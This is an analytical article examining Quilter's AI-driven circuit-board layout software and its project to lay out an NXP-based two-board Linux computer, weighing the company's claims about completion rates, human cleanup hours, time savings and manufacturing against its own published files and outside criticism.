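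Quilter's statements about its training data are not entirely consistent. Its product page says the software is "never trained on human-designed boards" and that the data are entirely synthetic and don't come from customers' design files. The documentation makes this promise only to paying customers. The terms of the free version allow Quilter to train on the files users upload, and Quilter's *Physics-Driven AI for PCB Layout Automation* says the software uses uploaded boards to generate synthetic ones. The two accounts may be compatible if Quilter takes only the parts, nets and outline from these files and discards any human layout. But the files can include parts and traces the user has already placed, and the terms don't exclude them.

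### The comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Quilter often compares its software to AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 program for playing the board game Go. Unlike the first AlphaGo, which learned partly from human games, AlphaGo Zero learned only by playing against itself. It won 100 games to 0 against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol. A network that DeepMind trained on human games for comparison was better at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

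Both problems involve a long series of decisions with far too many possibilities to check, and in both a bad early move may not do damage until much later. The comparison also works fairly well for the geometric side of layout, because a program can determine quickly and exactly whether two pins are connected and whether two traces are too close.

It works much less well for the electrical side. The rules of Go are exact and take almost no time to apply, so the result of a practice game is reliable. Predicting how a board will behave requires calculating its electric and magnetic fields, and doing this accurately for a whole board is too slow to repeat for millions of practice layouts, so the software approximates. For instance, its impedance calculations treat the fields as if they changed slowly, which Quilter says may be inaccurate above 6 GHz.

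As a result, training improves the score, which isn't quite the same as improving the board. Suppose 100 candidates pass every check, but 5 of them have a crosstalk problem that the checks can't detect. If the ranking favors short traces and tight packing, those 5 may well end up near the top, because tight packing caused the crosstalk. Searching more candidates can make this worse. Building the board shows reliably whether it works, but takes days at best, so a company can use it to test the software occasionally but not to train it.

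AlphaGo Zero also had a constant supply of suitable practice, because its opponent was always exactly as good as it was. Layout has no opponent, and every job has a different outline, parts and rules. Somebody has to produce practice boards, and how closely they resemble real ones affects the result. In the CADET experiments, Song and colleagues also trained a program by reinforcement learning alone on small, sparse synthetic boards, and it made 74 percent of the connections on the real test boards. Training on more realistic synthetic boards raised this to 92 percent, but the share of faultless boards hardly changed.

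### What Quilter has not published

Quilter has not published its reward function, the design of its neural networks, the amount of computing it used for training, or results on public test boards. It's unclear how much of the routing the networks do. The April 2024 speedup came from better code and a better algorithm in the local router, which suggests that at least the local router was conventional. Quilter hasn't reported a comparison in which a simple search replaces the trained policy on the same boards, so outsiders can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributes.

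Published research covers most of the same steps, but usually one at a time. Kaphle's 2022 MIT thesis, connected with Cadence, came closest to the AlphaGo Zero approach, with a tree search that generates its own training data for board layout. *FanoutNet* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied reinforcement learning to fanout, a step Quilter's customers had to do by hand until the company automated it in 2026, according to COTS Journal's *Automated BGA Fanout Headlines Quilter’s 2026 Releases*. *Component Centric Placement Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, 2026) makes placement much easier by fixing the main chip in the center and placing the small parts around it, close to the pins they connect to.

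The boards in the two LG routing studies are also far smaller than Quilter's. The PCBWorld program, which had trained only on synthetic boards with 8 to 21 pads, beat Freerouting on small real boards (86 percent without faults, against 80) but lost on the ten larger ones (45 percent against 78). The CADET program caught up on boards of that larger size four months later, but Song and colleagues didn't test it on boards with more than 100 pads or more than two layers. Quilter's computer has 5,141 pins on two eight-layer boards. Quilter may be well ahead of the published research, its results may depend more on conventional algorithms and on the engineers who prepare the input, or both may be true.

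### Stated limits

In December 2025 Nesterenko told VentureBeat that the software could handle boards with up to about 10,000 pins and signals up to about 10 GHz. The most complex boards have more than 100,000 connections, and advanced radar can work at 100 GHz. He also said that on some boards the software wouldn't complete enough of the layout to make the cleanup worthwhile.

Quilter's documentation from a year later gives lower limits. It recommends the software for boards with fewer than 5,000 pins, low to medium density, signals below 6 GHz, and at most 48 volts and 10 amperes. The documentation describes where the software is most likely to succeed, while Nesterenko was probably describing the most it could do, so the lower limits don't necessarily mean that the software got worse. Both of the 2025 computer's boards have fewer than 5,000 pins.

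Quilter was still replacing basic parts of the software in 2026. In September it released an early version of a new router for boards with fewer than 400 pins. Quilter says the new router produces better routing and completes more connections. The software also couldn't yet use blind or buried vias, which join only some of the layers and leave space free on the others. Very dense boards often need them, and Quilter described adding them as a long-running project.

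## Laying out the computer in 2025: what people supplied and what the software did

The project started from the files NXP publishes for its kit, which include the schematics and finished layouts of both boards. Quilter intended to keep the schematics identical, but some parts were out of stock, so it swapped a couple of connectors and left out the Wi-Fi and Bluetooth module (Quilter, 2025). According to *Project Speedrun*, Quilter's main page about the computer, the storage chip also differs, with 32 GB where NXP's part has 16. These changes are minor, although leaving out a part also removes its connections, which makes a crowded board slightly easier to route.

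### What the engineers prepared

NXP drew its boards in Cadence Allegro, a layout program whose files Quilter's software couldn't read at the time, so the engineers converted everything to Altium Designer. Conversion can introduce errors, which the engineers ruled out by first building NXP's original layout from the converted files. The agenda for a later online demonstration by Quilter lists conversion among the problems with NXP's files, along with their age and the supply of parts.

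They then annotated the schematic, labeling the power nets, the fast interfaces and the nets that needed a particular impedance. They made sure the bypass capacitors followed the wiring pattern that the software recognizes, and grouped parts that belong together, such as everything in the 3.3-volt supply.

Next, the engineers drew the outline of the baseboard in the board file and placed the connectors, buttons, switches and mounting holes. The software treats any part already on the board as fixed and places only the parts the engineer has left outside the outline.

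Altium can turn each group of parts into a "room", a region of the board where the group has to stay. The engineers positioned these rooms by hand, keeping noisy power circuits away from sensitive analog ones, putting fast interfaces near the appropriate edges, and leaving space for traces between the processor, the memory and the connectors. The software then arranged the parts inside the rooms.

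A floor plan like this makes layout much easier. If an engineer divides 20 parts into four groups of five and gives each group five of the 20 positions, about 207 million arrangements remain, roughly 12 billion times fewer than without the groups. These numbers are only an illustration, because real parts don't sit in a fixed set of positions. The engineers' choices also tend to rule out the worst arrangements. Quilter describes the floor plan as the engineers' job and says this division gives the software its best chance of success.

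After uploading the files, the engineers checked how the software had interpreted them. It had found most of the bypass capacitors by itself, but it sometimes misclassifies a few, so the engineers checked the whole list. It had also found the differential pairs from net names ending in _P and _N. The engineers set an impedance target for each pair, marked the nets that carry high currents, and turned on copper pours for those nets. They also flagged the crystals and switching converters.

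The engineers also chose the stack-up instead of leaving it to the software. They specified eight layers, with materials and copper thicknesses that suited the manufacturer, Sierra Circuits.

Quilter compares all this to the meeting in which an engineer explains a circuit to a layout specialist. The comparison seems mostly fair, since a specialist would also need the schematic, the outline, the connector positions and the electrical requirements. However, a specialist would often also draw the floor plan, and would certainly place the parts on the module, which Quilter's software did not do.

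### The baseboard

Quilter originally planned to build only the module. Near the end of the project, the company ran the baseboard through the software "just for fun", and the software did well without extra work (Quilter, 2025).

The software made several attempts with different starting points and constraints. In the run that produced the chosen layout, it placed a little over 500 parts and routed about 2,000 pins in about 27 hours, making 98.4 percent of the connections with traces and gaps of at least 3.5 mil.

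It also produced a layout with about 99 percent of the connections made, but with traces and gaps as small as 3 mil. Finer rules make routing easier because more traces fit into the same space. If traces and gaps both have width $t$, then $n$ traces between two pads need $n$ widths and $n+1$ gaps:

$$(2n+1)\,t$$

Pads 21 mil apart leave room for two traces at 3.5 mil, three at 3 mil or four at 2 mil. One more trace through a bottleneck can complete a connection that would otherwise stay open.

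The engineers rejected the more complete layout because fewer manufacturers can make it. At 3.5 mil, even low-cost companies such as JLCPCB can produce the board. The wider choice of manufacturers mattered little for the computer itself, since Sierra made both boards and could etch much finer traces. According to Quilter's *Compiling an AI-Designed Computer* (2025), the aim was to stay within the limits of manufacturers that customers might already use.

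This choice probably left about ten extra connections to finish by hand. Quilter doesn't give the total number of connections, but the pin count sets limits on it. A net with $k$ pins needs $k-1$ connections, so 2,000 pins would need 1,000 connections if every net had two pins, and almost 2,000 if a few enormous nets contained all the pins. The chosen layout therefore left roughly 16 to 32 connections open and the rejected one 10 to 20. These estimates use rounded figures and assume that every pin needs a connection.

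### The module

The module was much harder to lay out than the baseboard, and took most of the project's development time. It packs the processor, memory and storage chip into a small space. If the baseboard has 2,000 of the computer's 5,141 pins, the module has about 3,100.

Quilter's engineers simplified the task in two ways. They kept the part positions from NXP's human-made layout, and they drew part of the fanout by hand, including the most delicate traces leading out from under the chips with dense grids of contacts. Quilter said it did this so that the project could concentrate on routing, length matching and copper pours.

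This is a reasonable way to develop a router, but it leaves out the part of the problem that Quilter considers most important. Quilter's *Can LLMs Design PCBs?* (2026) argues that placement and routing are one problem, and that a program given a fixed placement repeats the mistake of the old autorouters. On the module, Quilter's own software was given a fixed placement, and an unusually good one, because NXP's designer had already routed the whole board with the parts in those positions.

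Even with this help, the software made only 60 to 70 percent of the connections in its first runs and failed to route most of the differential pairs. It did not match any trace lengths, and it left out the copper pours and high-current nets. The engineers kept improving the software and ran the module through it every night.

The software eventually made about 96 percent of the connections at 3 mil. At 2 mil, it made 98.7 percent in a little over 15 hours, with no design rule violations. The engineers chose the 2 mil layout, although on the baseboard they had accepted fewer finished connections to keep the traces wider. The difference in completion was larger on the module, and a person would have had to fit the missing connections into a much more crowded board.

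The table puts the results side by side. The last column uses the same rough arithmetic as before, with 3,100 pins for the module.

| Layout | Smallest trace and gap | Connections made | Connections left open (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard, rejected | 3 mil | about 99% | 10–20 |
| Baseboard, chosen | 3.5 mil | 98.4% | 16–32 |
| Module, early runs | not given | 60–70% | 470–1,240 |
| Module, at 3 mil | 3 mil | about 96% | 60–125 |
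| Module, chosen | 2 mil | 98.7% | 20–40 |

The two chosen layouts together left between 36 and 72 connections for people to make. The software made thousands, but the last traces on a board are usually the hardest, as Quilter noted in 2024.

NXP's designer had finished the module with traces and gaps of about 3.2 mil. In the 3 mil runs, the software had slightly finer rules but left 4 percent of the connections open. It didn't finish at 2 mil either, although about 60 percent more traces fit across a wide channel at that size than at 3.2 mil. On this board, the software was a weaker router than the person whose work it was meant to reproduce. Quilter acknowledges that it didn't match the human design and lists closing the gap as future work.

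### What finer traces cost

Manufacturers form traces by dissolving the copper around them with a chemical, which also eats into the sides of the trace. A narrow trace loses a larger share of its width this way, so very fine traces generally need thinner copper and closer control of the process. Small errors also matter more, since half a mil is 14 percent of the width of a 3.5 mil trace but 25 percent of a 2 mil one. At the same copper thickness, a 2 mil trace also has 1.6 times the resistance of a 3.2 mil one.

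For Quilter, the most visible drawback was the extra time needed to make the module, which required a more advanced process than the baseboard. Sierra could make the baseboard on its standard schedule of three days for the bare board and three for assembly. Quilter says it paid standard commercial rates for both. A customer with an ordinary supplier might have been unable to order the module, and would then have had to use the 3 mil layout and finish perhaps three times as many connections by hand.

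Some traces on the module were wider than 2 mil. After routing, an experimental step in the software spread the traces out and widened them to increase the margin for error. According to Quilter's *Cleaning Up* (2025), most traces were wider in the software's layout than in the one the engineers finally sent to Sierra. Wider traces help with reliability, but a board still needs the advanced process if it has 2 mil traces or gaps anywhere.

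### Who did what

The next table divides the work between NXP, Quilter's engineers and the software. "Engineers" always means Quilter's engineers.

| Task | Baseboard | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the parts | NXP, with a few changes by engineers | NXP, with a few changes by engineers |
| Drawing the schematic | NXP | NXP |
| Dividing the circuit between two boards | NXP | NXP |
| Converting the files | Engineers | Engineers |
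| Marking special nets and setting impedance targets | Engineers | Engineers |
| Finding bypass capacitors and differential pairs | Software, checked by engineers | Software, checked by engineers |
| Choosing the stack-up | Engineers | Engineers |
| Positioning the connectors | Engineers | NXP |
| Floor plan | Engineers | NXP |
| Placing the other parts | Software | NXP |
| Fanout | Software | Engineers in part, software for the rest |
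| Routing | Software (98.4%), then engineers | Software (98.7%), then engineers |
| Length matching | Quilter gives no details | Software, then engineers |
| Copper pours | Software, then engineers | Software, then engineers |
| Checking the rules during layout | Software | Software |
| Choosing among the finished layouts | Engineers | Engineers |
| Final corrections | Engineers | Engineers |

The final corrections included moving some parts and enlarging copper pours, as Quilter's *Cleaning Up an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) describes. Quilter's *Download Project Speedrun Design Files* offers three versions of each board: the input, the software's unedited layout, and the corrected layout that went to the manufacturer. Readers with a layout program can use these files to check much of the table.

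The software placed about 60 percent of the computer's parts (a little over 500 of 843). The rest are the parts on the module and the fixed parts on the baseboard. The percentage comes from rounded figures, and it is lower if Quilter's 500 includes the connectors that the engineers placed. The software's share is smaller when measured by pins, because the baseboard has only about 39 percent of them. NXP had placed everything on the module, including the processor and memory, whose positions matter most for the fast signals.

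The software routed the large majority of the connections on both boards, though the hand-drawn fanout gave it a head start on some of the hardest ones. This is a considerable achievement for an automatic router on a board with such fast memory, and the table may obscure it.

Quilter's shorter accounts leave out most of these distinctions. The project page lists "Placed and routed by Quilter" as a specification of the whole computer, which is true of the baseboard but not of the module. It also gives the software's running time for the entire system as 27 hours, but that was the time for the baseboard alone, and the module took about 15 hours more. If the two jobs ran at the same time, 27 hours could still be the correct elapsed time, but it excludes all the earlier nightly runs.

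Press reports simplified this further. Electronics Lab wrote that the software completed 98 percent of the placement, routing and initial physics checks in 27 hours, but the 98 percent is a routing completion rate and does not measure how much of the placement the software did.

The project page also credits a single engineer, Ben Jordan, with preparing the design and submitting the jobs. That may be accurate, but the detailed accounts also describe a team improving the software between runs. Without those improvements, the module would have stayed at 60 or 70 percent.

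### Development on the test board

Quilter's module served as both a development case and a test case for its software. People who build learning programs usually keep the two separate, because a program adjusted until it passes a particular test may have become better only at that test rather than in general.

The software reached 98.7 percent on this module after engineers had spent most of the project working on it. A customer uploading an equally difficult board for the first time would probably have gotten a lower figure, though one above the 60 to 70 percent of the early runs, because the software had improved.

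How much worse depends on what the engineers changed. Most fast boards need length matching, copper pours and differential pairs, so improvements there should carry over to other designs. The computer project used three features that Quilter added to its product in 2025: placement regions, pours for high-current nets and the ability to read a stack-up from the input file. But if an engineer changes the order in which the software routes nets, and keeps the change because the module's completion rate went up, the change may help only on that module. Quilter hasn't published a list of the changes, so it's hard to tell how many were of each kind.

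Repeated runs also tend to make the result look better than a typical run would. A layout search with random starting points will do better on some nights than on others, even if nobody changes the software, and Quilter could stop when it had a layout good enough to build. The company hasn't said how many nightly runs there were. Selecting a good run matters less here than it would in a scientific comparison, because customers also receive many candidates and choose the one they like best. But they might not be willing to repeat a 15-hour job for weeks.

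The baseboard is better evidence that the improvements were general. The engineers ran the software on it after most of the work on the module and reported a good result without any special effort, so it is the closest thing in the project to a fresh test. But it was an easier board, with a floor plan drawn by people, so it doesn't show how the software would handle a second module. The test may also have been less fresh than this suggests, because the introduction to Quilter's November article describes engineers refining the software every night while it laid out the baseboard. The body of the article is more specific and probably more reliable.

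This is consistent with Quilter's claim about synthetic training data. The engineers changed the surrounding algorithms themselves and had NXP's finished layout to compare with, so the program could benefit from a human design without training on it.

Quilter also says it fed the later human corrections back into the software, and that early tests showed a further 20 to 30 percent reduction in cleanup time. It doesn't say which boards it tested. If they were the same two boards, a reduction would be unsurprising, because the corrections would already have included solutions to some of the problems. The article is also unclear about what had changed. It first describes calculating the delay through vias as something Quilter still had to add, and later as something the software was already doing.

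Quilter was fairly open about using the board for development, and a difficult real board is a good way to find a layout program's limits. The main problem is treating the same board as a measure of the software's general performance. Quilter concedes that its evidence is self-published and that readers should weigh it accordingly. A more informative test would be to freeze the software, run it on several boards of similar difficulty that Quilter's engineers had never worked on, and report every result, including the layouts that weren't worth finishing.

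## Human corrections and the claimed saving of time

Engineers had to clean up the software's layouts before sending them to the manufacturer. Quilter reports that this took 12 hours for the baseboard and 26.5 hours for the module, or 38.5 hours in total. It compares this with the 428 hours that professional designers quoted for laying out both boards by hand. Critics argue that little of the software's layout survived the cleanup and that 428 hours is far too high for manual work.

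### What the engineers changed

Much of the time went into copper pours. The software had drawn pours for the power nets, but the engineers wanted larger ones, which lose less voltage. A crowded board rarely has free space next to a pour. If an engineer widens a 2 mil power trace to 15 mil in a channel packed with 2 mil traces and 2 mil gaps, the extra 13 mil takes the space of three or four neighboring traces, which then have to move. Some may have to move to another layer through new vias. This changes their timing, so the engineer has to match their lengths again. Quilter describes chains of small changes like this on both boards.

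Quilter says in its November version of the cleanup article that widening the clearance between high-current pours on the module from 9 to 14 mil reduced the voltage loss by 12 percent. This can't be right as written, because a wider gap between two pours leaves less copper. The numbers make more sense if they refer to the width of the copper at a narrow point. Widening the copper there from 9 to 14 mil would lower the resistance of that stretch by 36 percent, which would reduce the voltage loss along the whole path by 12 percent if the stretch originally accounted for a third of the path's resistance.

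The engineers also moved parts on the baseboard. One was an inductor labeled L102, which the software had placed some distance from its switching converter. The voltage on the copper between these two parts changes abruptly many thousands of times a second, which creates radio noise, so engineers keep this connection as short as possible. Fitting L102 right beside the converter required shifting several neighboring parts and reopening space for traces. Quilter doesn't say whether the original position had failed a physics rule check.

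The engineers must also have made the 36 to 72 connections that the software left unfinished, although the December article doesn't list this among the main tasks.

### How via delay upset the matched traces

The other big job on the module was redoing the length matching, because the software had left out the time signals spend in vias. In its 2019 guide, NXP tells designers to include this delay and names the Allegro setting that does so. The correction therefore met a known requirement of this memory and had little to do with the engineers' taste.

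In *Pin-Package Delay and Via Delay in High Speed Length Tuning*, Peterson (2022) uses a simple calculation to estimate a delay of about 10 picoseconds for a via through a board 1.57 mm thick, but warns that real vias can differ a lot. On a board as thick as NXP's module (1.2 mm), two such vias would add about 15 picoseconds, compared with Quilter's figure of 18 for a pair.

This delay does no harm if every signal in a group passes through the same vias. But on NXP's module, two groups of data signals stay on the top layer while their timing signals go down to the bottom layer and back up. The table shows, in picoseconds, what happens if a program matches such a group without counting vias. The package and data trace delays come from NXP, the via delay comes from Quilter, and the length of the timing trace is what the program would choose.

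| Signal | Trace | Package | Vias | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 89 | 45 | 0 | 134 |
| Timing, vias ignored | 85 | 49 | – | 134 |
| Timing, vias included | 85 | 49 | 18 | 152 |

The program reports a perfect match, but the timing signal arrives 18 picoseconds late, and NXP allows only 10. The engineer can fix this by shortening the timing trace by about 108 mil. If that trace is already direct, the engineer has to lengthen the group's nine data traces instead, including one that marks which data to ignore. This adds almost an inch of trace in total to one of the most crowded parts of the board.

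Adding a fixed amount per via wouldn't solve the problem either. On NXP's module, a signal that goes only from the top layer to the third travels through less than a fifth of the board's thickness, so it is delayed much less than one that goes to the bottom. The program has to account for how far each signal travels inside each via.

An error of 18 picoseconds is about 5 percent of the time each bit lasts. The memory might have worked anyway, with less margin for other errors. Quilter couldn't easily have tested this, because the uncorrected module was missing connections.

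### Refinement or rescue

Quilter says that cleanup was "not a rescue operation" and describes most of the changes as matters of preference and comfort. According to the December article, the module's layout remained fundamentally the software's. Quilter's overview page adds that there were "no rip-ups", which would mean that nobody had to delete and redraw traces. But the cleanup article describes shifting traces and rerouting small regions. Electronics Lab repeated a weaker version of the claim, that the cleanup needed no significant rip-ups.

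The November article has a similar problem. It says the engineers spent 26.5 hours refining work that the software had already done within tolerance, but then says much of this time went into correcting length matching that had ignored via delay. It also describes a 42 mil mismatch in the memory signals as "well inside the margin", though that is about 7 picoseconds, or 70 percent of NXP's allowance for data signals.

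The most detailed criticism is a comment on Hacker News, in a discussion of the announcement that whynotmaybe started. The commenter, who uses the name rasz and is apparently an engineer, compared the software's module layout with the corrected one and made several specific claims:

- On two 1.8-volt supply nets, the software drew wide traces up to the first tight spot and then narrowed them to 2 mil. The engineer replaced the narrow traces with 15 mil ones.
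- The engineer removed more than half of the routing, including the most time-consuming part, and moved large groups of signals to other layers.
- The software made no attempt to match the lengths of the flash memory traces.
- An Ethernet signal called ENET_TD2 loops over itself while crossing three layers. The engineer apparently overlooked this and lengthened a neighboring signal to match it.

The commenter rasz thought that very little of the software's work was left and that the engineer had salvaged the design. rasz described this as an impression from a quick glance, without reviewing the part placement or running any simulation.

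The claim about the power traces is plausible, since Quilter also says that the engineers widened power copper. It's harder to tell whether the board would have failed without this change. An inch of 2 mil trace in copper 35 micrometers thick has a resistance of about 0.25 ohms, 7.5 times that of a 15 mil trace. At 0.1 amperes it would lose 25 millivolts, or 1.4 percent of a 1.8-volt supply, which is probably acceptable, but the 7 percent loss at 0.5 amperes probably isn't. The answer depends on the current and the length of the narrow stretches, and rasz gives neither. The commenter also objects, correctly, that low-cost manufacturers can barely make 2 mil traces, but Quilter had designed the whole module for Sierra's finer process.

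If the Ethernet loop is there, it is ugly but probably harmless. At gigabit speed, each bit on such a line lasts about 4 nanoseconds, twelve times as long as a memory bit, so a little extra length matters much less than it would on a memory line. The loop would also be an example of the software's routing being left in place during the cleanup.

The larger dispute is about how much of the layout the engineers redid. A quick comparison of the two versions may exaggerate the amount, because the experimental step had widened most traces in the software's layout. A trace that was only narrowed afterwards looks different in the two files, even though nobody rerouted it.

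The two sides may also be measuring different things. NXP's guide lists 68 signals for a memory connection of this type, and the module has between 1,550 and 3,100 connections. An engineer could redo every memory trace and leave more than 95 percent of the connections alone. Quilter could then say the layout was still the software's, and a critic could reply that a person had done the most important part. But this wouldn't reconcile Quilter's account with rasz's claim that more than half of the routing was gone.

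Quilter published both versions of each board and invited people to inspect them. A fairly simple program could settle the question by measuring how much of the copper stayed where it was, but nobody seems to have published such a comparison. *Slashdot's Dual-PCB Linux Computer With 843 Components Designed By AI*, a discussion with 71 comments, contains plenty of argument about the project but apparently no inspection of the files. Quilter doesn't seem to have replied to rasz in the Hacker News thread. Until somebody does the comparison, it seems reasonable to believe the engineers rerouted a substantial part of the module's most difficult wiring, and to treat "more than half" as one person's estimate.

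### 38.5 hours against 428

Quilter's figures give these ratios:

| Board | Quoted for manual layout | Cleanup | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseboard | 238 hours | 12 hours | 19.8 |
| Module | 190 hours | 26.5 hours | 7.2 |
| Both | 428 hours | 38.5 hours | 11.1 |

The press release rounds them to an 11-fold acceleration overall and a 20-fold one on the baseboard.

The 428 hours are an estimate, since nobody laid out the boards by hand for the comparison. Quilter says it sent the designs to professionals for quotes. It doesn't name them or say how many it asked, whether they knew that NXP's finished layouts were available, or whether their quotes included time for reviews and revisions. Both quotes come to roughly half an hour per part, so the designers may have used a rule of thumb. They expected the module to take less time than the baseboard, although Quilter found the module much harder.

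According to a comment by rasz, a figure like 428 hours may be accurate in a large company where several teams have to coordinate, but is about ten times too high for a single engineer. rasz cites a time-lapse video by an engineer known as Tesla500, who laid out the hardest part of the Chronos high-speed camera's board by hand about 13 years earlier. This part connected a processor to DDR3 memory, then fairly new, and took about 38 hours to lay out.

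The example is useful, but rasz compares it with the wrong number. The 38.5 hours cover two boards, and the camera layout resembles only the module, which took 26.5 hours to clean up. On that basis the software saved about 30 percent, not counting the placement and partial fanout that people had already done for Quilter's module. DDR3 is also slower than the memory in Quilter's computer, and an engineer who publishes videos of difficult layouts is probably faster than most. One case isn't enough to establish the normal time for this kind of work, but it does make the quote look less reliable.

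How much the engineers could have redone depends on whether the 190-hour quote is accurate. If laying out the module takes 190 hours, the 26.5 hours of cleanup were enough to redo only about 14 percent of it, and rasz must be wrong that the engineers redid more than half of the routing. If the layout takes 19 hours, a tenth of the quote, an engineer could have redone most of the module during cleanup, and the software would have saved no time on it.

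Quilter's 38.5 hours cover only cleanup, so they exclude all the preparation, from converting the files to checking how the software had interpreted the design. A human layout specialist would need some of that preparation too, but the quotes probably included the baseboard's floor plan and the module's placement and fanout, which Quilter's hours also exclude.

The November article also excludes the time spent preparing the manufacturing files because it is the same in either workflow, which is reasonable if the quotes excluded it too. However, VentureBeat describes cleanup as including the final fabrication files.

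The hours also exclude the engineers' work on the software, which took up most of the project. Leaving that work out makes sense for a finished product, because a customer doesn't have to repeat it. But the cleanup would have taken much longer with the software as it was when the project began.

The next table shows how much the ratio depends on these choices. The columns add preparation time beyond what a human layout specialist would need. The rows use the quoted 428 hours, half of that, and a tenth of it, as rasz suggests. The extra hours are only illustrations, since Quilter hasn't published how long its preparation took.

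| Manual layout | No extra preparation | 20 extra hours | 40 extra hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 428 hours | 11.1 | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 214 hours | 5.6 | 3.7 | 2.7 |
| 43 hours | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A ratio below 1 means that using the software took longer. The saving is still large if the quote is double the true figure and preparation took a full working week. It disappears only if the quote is too high by roughly the factor rasz claims.

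Quilter's November article also gives a different baseline, 70 to 90 hours of cleanup after an ordinary layout of similar complexity. It says this project needed under 30 hours, a threefold improvement, but "under 30" is true only of the module. With both boards, the improvement is about twofold. The December version drops this comparison and says that cleanup is a small step when people do the layout by hand.

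The 38.5 hours were spent correcting two layouts that other people had helped prepare, but the description became broader as other pages repeated the figure. Quilter's article on preparing the boards counts the hours as layout time and identifies them as cleanup. Its download page says engineers spent about 38.5 hours "end-to-end", and its review of the year calls them the human engineering work behind the finished design. Bild's *From Zero to SBC in Just One Week* presents them as the total engineer time.

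### What "one week" means

In Quilter's press release, the week runs from a schematic to manufacturing-ready files. The trade magazine PCD&F and Nijhawan use the same definition. VentureBeat also includes fabrication of the boards in the week, and TechRadar's *AI designed this Linux computer with 843 parts and dual-PCBs* says that the team designed and assembled the computer in that time. *3DTested's Dual PCB Linux computer with 843 components designed by AI*, a copy of the Tom's Hardware report, describes a week of AI processing plus 38.5 hours of human help, although the software's final run on the baseboard took only 27 hours. Bild says the computer started Linux "after a week of fixing things up".

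The longer versions can't be right. Quilter says that making and assembling the baseboard alone took six days, and the module took longer. With the software's running time and the cleanup, even the baseboard took more than a week. Some of the confusion started with Quilter, which claimed "38.5 hours from schematic to working boards" in its November cleanup article. That is too short for the manufacturing alone. Quilter also says in the article that the project fitted ten weeks of work into two days, but an engineer would have to work more than 19 hours a day to fit 38.5 hours into two days.

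Finishing the layout in a week is possible, but tight. One engineer working eight hours a day needs almost five days for 38.5 hours of cleanup. If both software runs start on Monday morning, the module is ready overnight, and the engineer can start correcting it on Tuesday while the software is still working on the baseboard. The engineer then finishes on Saturday, if all the preparation was complete before Monday. The actual project involved many nightly runs over a longer period, so the week is probably the total time for the steps that were included, rather than a single calendar week.

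VentureBeat gives the conventional time from schematic to fabricated boards as 11 weeks. That is almost exactly 428 hours at 40 hours a week, which leaves no time for manufacturing, so the figure seems to cover only one designer's layout work. Two designers, each taking one board, could finish that work in about six weeks.

Quilter says in its press release that weekly cycles would let one engineer produce 52 designs a year, where a team now typically produces four. For boards like these, cleanup would take 38.5 hours of every 40-hour week, leaving the engineer 1.5 hours to choose the parts, draw the next schematic, prepare the files and test the previous week's boards. Fifty-two designs a year is more realistic for the simpler test equipment that most of Quilter's customers want, if cleanup on those boards takes only a few hours.

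## Manufacture, first boot and tests

Sierra Circuits built the computer twice for Quilter. The first build used NXP's own layout for both boards, from files that Quilter's engineers had converted to Altium. Those boards worked, which confirmed that the circuit and the file conversion were sound, that the engineers had bought suitable parts, and that they knew how to load the software. If the boards with the AI layout then failed, the layout would be the likely cause.

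Because the computer consists of two boards, the engineers could also test each new board separately. A module with NXP's layout plugs into Quilter's baseboard, and the other way round:

| Module | Baseboard | Likely cause if only this combination fails |
|---|---|---|
| NXP's layout | Quilter's layout | The new baseboard |
| Quilter's layout | NXP's layout | The new module |
| Quilter's layout | Quilter's layout | Something in how the two new boards work together |

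Quilter's *Validating an AI-Designed Computer* (2025) reports that the engineers tried the new baseboards with a known-good NXP module before the new modules arrived. Quilter's *AI‑Designed Computer System*, which announces a live demonstration on March 26, 2026, lists all three combinations.

So "booted on the first try" means that the first order of both new layouts worked without a respin. The circuit had been built before, these engineers had already started such a computer, and the baseboard had already run with another module. These were sensible precautions, but they removed several of the usual ways a first version can fail.

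### What Sierra questioned and changed

Sierra kept to its six-day schedule for the baseboard, but the module took longer. Manufacturers usually start counting the days only after the customer has answered their questions about the files, and Sierra's engineers had many. Quilter's *Manufacturing an AI-Designed Motherboard* (2026), written jointly with Sierra, lists 58 findings, 37 on the baseboard and 21 on the module. A finding is a reviewer's question and does not necessarily indicate a defect. Eighteen were about documentation, 17 about assembly, 13 about parts supply, and 10 about the physical design.

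Some of the routine findings could have stopped the computer from working. The original USB-C connector had gone out of stock, and the engineers downloaded the footprint (the pattern of pads and holes for a part) of its replacement from a library. In that footprint, the solder mask (a protective coating) covered pads that needed solder. Sierra's engineers corrected the mask openings before production. The operating system was later loaded over USB, so a badly soldered connector might have stopped the first boot very early.

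*Case Study* (Mitra, 2026), an article for Sierra, describes another fault, a short piece of trace on the baseboard that led nowhere. It was left over from the conversion to Altium, which the control boards were supposed to check. A stub like this can reflect signals without stopping a computer from starting, so a control board that boots doesn't prove that the files were free of errors.

Sierra also halved the thickness of the inner layers' copper, because 3-mil traces were too fine for the original 35-micrometer copper. Mitra doesn't specify which board this was. Halving the thickness doubles the resistance of any trace or pour of the same shape. If the change included the power layers, it may have canceled much of what Quilter's engineers had gained by enlarging the pours.

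The module needed a different way of making traces. Sierra plated copper onto a thin base layer only where a trace should be, rather than etching away unwanted copper. Quilter says this controls trace width to about 0.1 mil, five times as precisely as etching.

Some holes were also too close to copper for mechanical drilling, with a gap of only 3.5 mil. A mechanical drill can wander by 2 mil, the layers can shift by another 2 mil, and the edge of the finished hole can be 1.5 mil farther out than drawn. In the worst case, these errors add up to 5.5 mil and the hole hits the copper. Sierra therefore asked to laser-drill every connection between layers and stack the resulting vias, which lengthened production by adding rounds of pressing and drilling.

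Quilter concludes that the software's layout caused no manufacturing problems that a hand-routed board would have avoided. This seems fair for the 48 findings about documents, assembly and parts, but is less convincing for the other 10. Most of those 10 arose because Sierra's reviewers applied their standard rules to a board that Quilter had ordered in the most advanced process. A module with NXP's wider traces would not have needed that process.

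Sierra couldn't meet every impedance target either. Single traces on the module's outer layers came out at 62 ohms instead of 50, and Quilter accepted this by widening the tolerance to 30 percent, although NXP allows only 10. A signal passing from a 50-ohm section into a 62-ohm one reflects 12/112, or about 11 percent, of its voltage. Quilter argues that the memory can tolerate this and that timing matters more. The boards worked, but a deviation this large is a good reason to measure how much margin they have.

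### The first boot

Ben Jordan, the Quilter engineer who had prepared the designs, opened the box of new modules in a garage workshop during a video call and plugged one in. The computer then started up in several stages, each depending on more of the layout than the one before.

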